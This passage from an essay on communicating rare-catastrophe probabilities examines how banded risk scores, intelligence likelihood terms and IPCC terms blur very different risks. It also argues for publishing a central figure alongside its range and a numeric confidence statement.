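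Each of the three middle bands covers a fivefold difference, so a 5% risk and a 25% risk can appear in the same cell. Two risks in neighbouring bands might be nearly equal, at 0.9% and 1.1%, or 25 times apart, at 0.2% and 5%. The different periods also make scores harder to compare. An attack with a 4% chance in two years scores 3, but at the same rate its chance over five years is 9.7%, which would score 4.

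The bottom band has no lower limit, so an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance gets the same score as one with a 1 in a million chance. If each would kill a million people, and the government values a life at $10 million as before, the expected losses are $10 billion and $10 million. A $100 million programme to prevent the event would be excellent value in the first case and a waste in the second. All three alien forecasts belong in this band, as do five whole rows of Samotsvety's table: solar storms, the simulated universe, asteroids, aliens and strange physics.

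Bands also hide differences in severity. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the top score for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a disaster that kills 1,100 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills 840,000. Taleb's complaint about thresholds applies here, because most of the expected loss comes from disasters above the point where the score stops rising.

Bands have some advantages. The register covers 95 risks and scenarios, and local planners deciding what to prepare for may need only a rough ranking. Officials also have a classified assessment behind the public one, and departments estimate a percentage for natural hazards and accidents before converting it to a score. Publishing those percentages beside the bands would take little extra work where secrecy isn't a concern.

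### American and climate scales

US intelligence agencies use words with fixed probability ranges. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out seven ranges, from "almost no chance" or "remote" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). The US Intelligence Community reapproved the standards in June 2023. This scale is finer at the ends than the one on which "remote" covered everything up to 14%, but it has no term for probabilities under 1%, where seven of Samotsvety's 16 rows fall.

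Analysts may not use the scale much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst estimates that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited followed it. The article proposes four broader categories, the lowest of which apparently covers everything below 30%. That might suit questions about peace deals, but it would give every row in Samotsvety's table the same label.

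The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, defines its likelihood terms with overlapping probability ranges. "Very unlikely" means 0% to 10%, "extremely unlikely" means 0% to 5%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0% to 1%. The panel has no stronger term for a rare event, so "exceptionally unlikely" too would cover both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in a million chance. The panel rates confidence separately, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

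### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

American intelligence analysts also give confidence levels, usually high, moderate or low. Intelligence standards require them to state an event's likelihood and their confidence in that judgement in separate sentences, because "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" is ambiguous. They must also explain their confidence level.

The rule hasn't cleared up the confusion. According to a National Intelligence University paper (2024, written in 2019), agencies never agreed on what confidence levels mean. Analysts use much the same factors to choose a likelihood and a confidence level, and many seem to settle on "moderate" by default. As early as 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving percentages for its judgements and letters for its confidence in the sources, but it dropped the experiment.

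Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that people use "confidence" to mean three things: how good the evidence behind an estimate is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about it, and how much new information could change it. The last is close to what earlier sections called resilience. The three often go together, but a forecast of a rare disaster can deserve high confidence in one sense and low confidence in another. The table applies the three senses to three forecasts.

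| Forecast | Evidence | Range of reasonable opinion | How far new information could soon move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 hits Earth, as of 18 February 2025 (3.1%) | Telescope measurements | Narrow | Almost to 0%, or far higher |
| Natural pandemic in a decade (22%) | Four cases in a century | 10% to 30% | A few points |
| Alien invasion in a decade (0.00014%) | No cases | 1 in 400 million to 1 in 1,000 | Probably very little |

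One confidence level can't describe both how strong the evidence is for the estimates in these rows and how stable they are. The asteroid estimate had the best evidence but was the least stable, falling almost to zero within days. The alien estimate has the worst evidence, but no research that could be finished this year is likely to settle it.

A minister needs the last column to decide whether to wait. Paying for a deflection mission on 18 February would have been foolish if the launch could wait a week. Waiting for better evidence about aliens would gain almost nothing, so the minister might as well decide now. Someone who heard only "low confidence" might order a study in both cases. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment on national security professionals, each of the three meanings affected their judgement of high-stakes decisions differently, so officials can apparently use the distinctions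 when someone explains them.

UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) places each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact and uses arrows to show confidence. No arrow means high confidence, an arrow that crosses one boundary between bands means moderate confidence, and an arrow that crosses two means low confidence. The arrows give a rough range, which is easier to interpret than a label. But the lowest band has no boundary beneath it, so an arrow can show that a tiny probability might be too low but not that it might be a thousand times too high. Readers also can't tell whether the doubt comes from poor evidence, disagreement, or news that could arrive next week.

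### Four ways to publish the same forecast

The table writes out Samotsvety's pandemic and alien forecasts in four formats.

| Format | Natural pandemic | Alien invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 22% | 1 in 740,000 |
| Range alone | 10% to 30% | 1 in 400 million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Number with range | 22%; six forecasts ran from 10% to 30% | 1 in 740,000; three forecasts ran from 1 in 400 million to 1 in 1,000 |
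| Number with confidence | 22%, from four cases in a century; another month's work would probably move it two or three points | 1 in 740,000, with no past cases; another month's work would probably not help |

For the pandemic, every version of the forecast leads the government to buy the $100 million programme, so the number alone is adequate. For aliens, readers given only the number can't see how much the decision depends on the method of averaging, and those given only the range have to guess the middle. Giving both is better, as long as the forecaster explains how they calculated the number and that the range is the spread of three people's answers. Otherwise readers may mistake the range for something like a model's 95% interval.

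Unlike a range, the confidence statement explains why the forecasters disagree and whether waiting would help. It is also the easiest to do badly. The trust experiments suggest that a vague line such as "this figure is highly uncertain" would reduce trust more than a range does, so the statement should give numbers where possible, such as the number of cases, the number of forecasters, and how many points the estimate might move. Nobody seems to have tested a statement like this on the public with a probability as small as 1 in 740,000.

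For the alien forecast, the range and the confidence statement belong together, as in "about 1 in 740,000, a geometric mean of three guesses from 1 in 400 million to 1 in 1,000, with no past cases and little prospect of better evidence soon". This wording is clumsy, and a newspaper would cut most of it. But a forecaster who publishes a main figure with the range has at least some influence over which figure people remember. The register gave only a range, 5% to 25%, and a headline reported it as 25% because there was no main figure to repeat.
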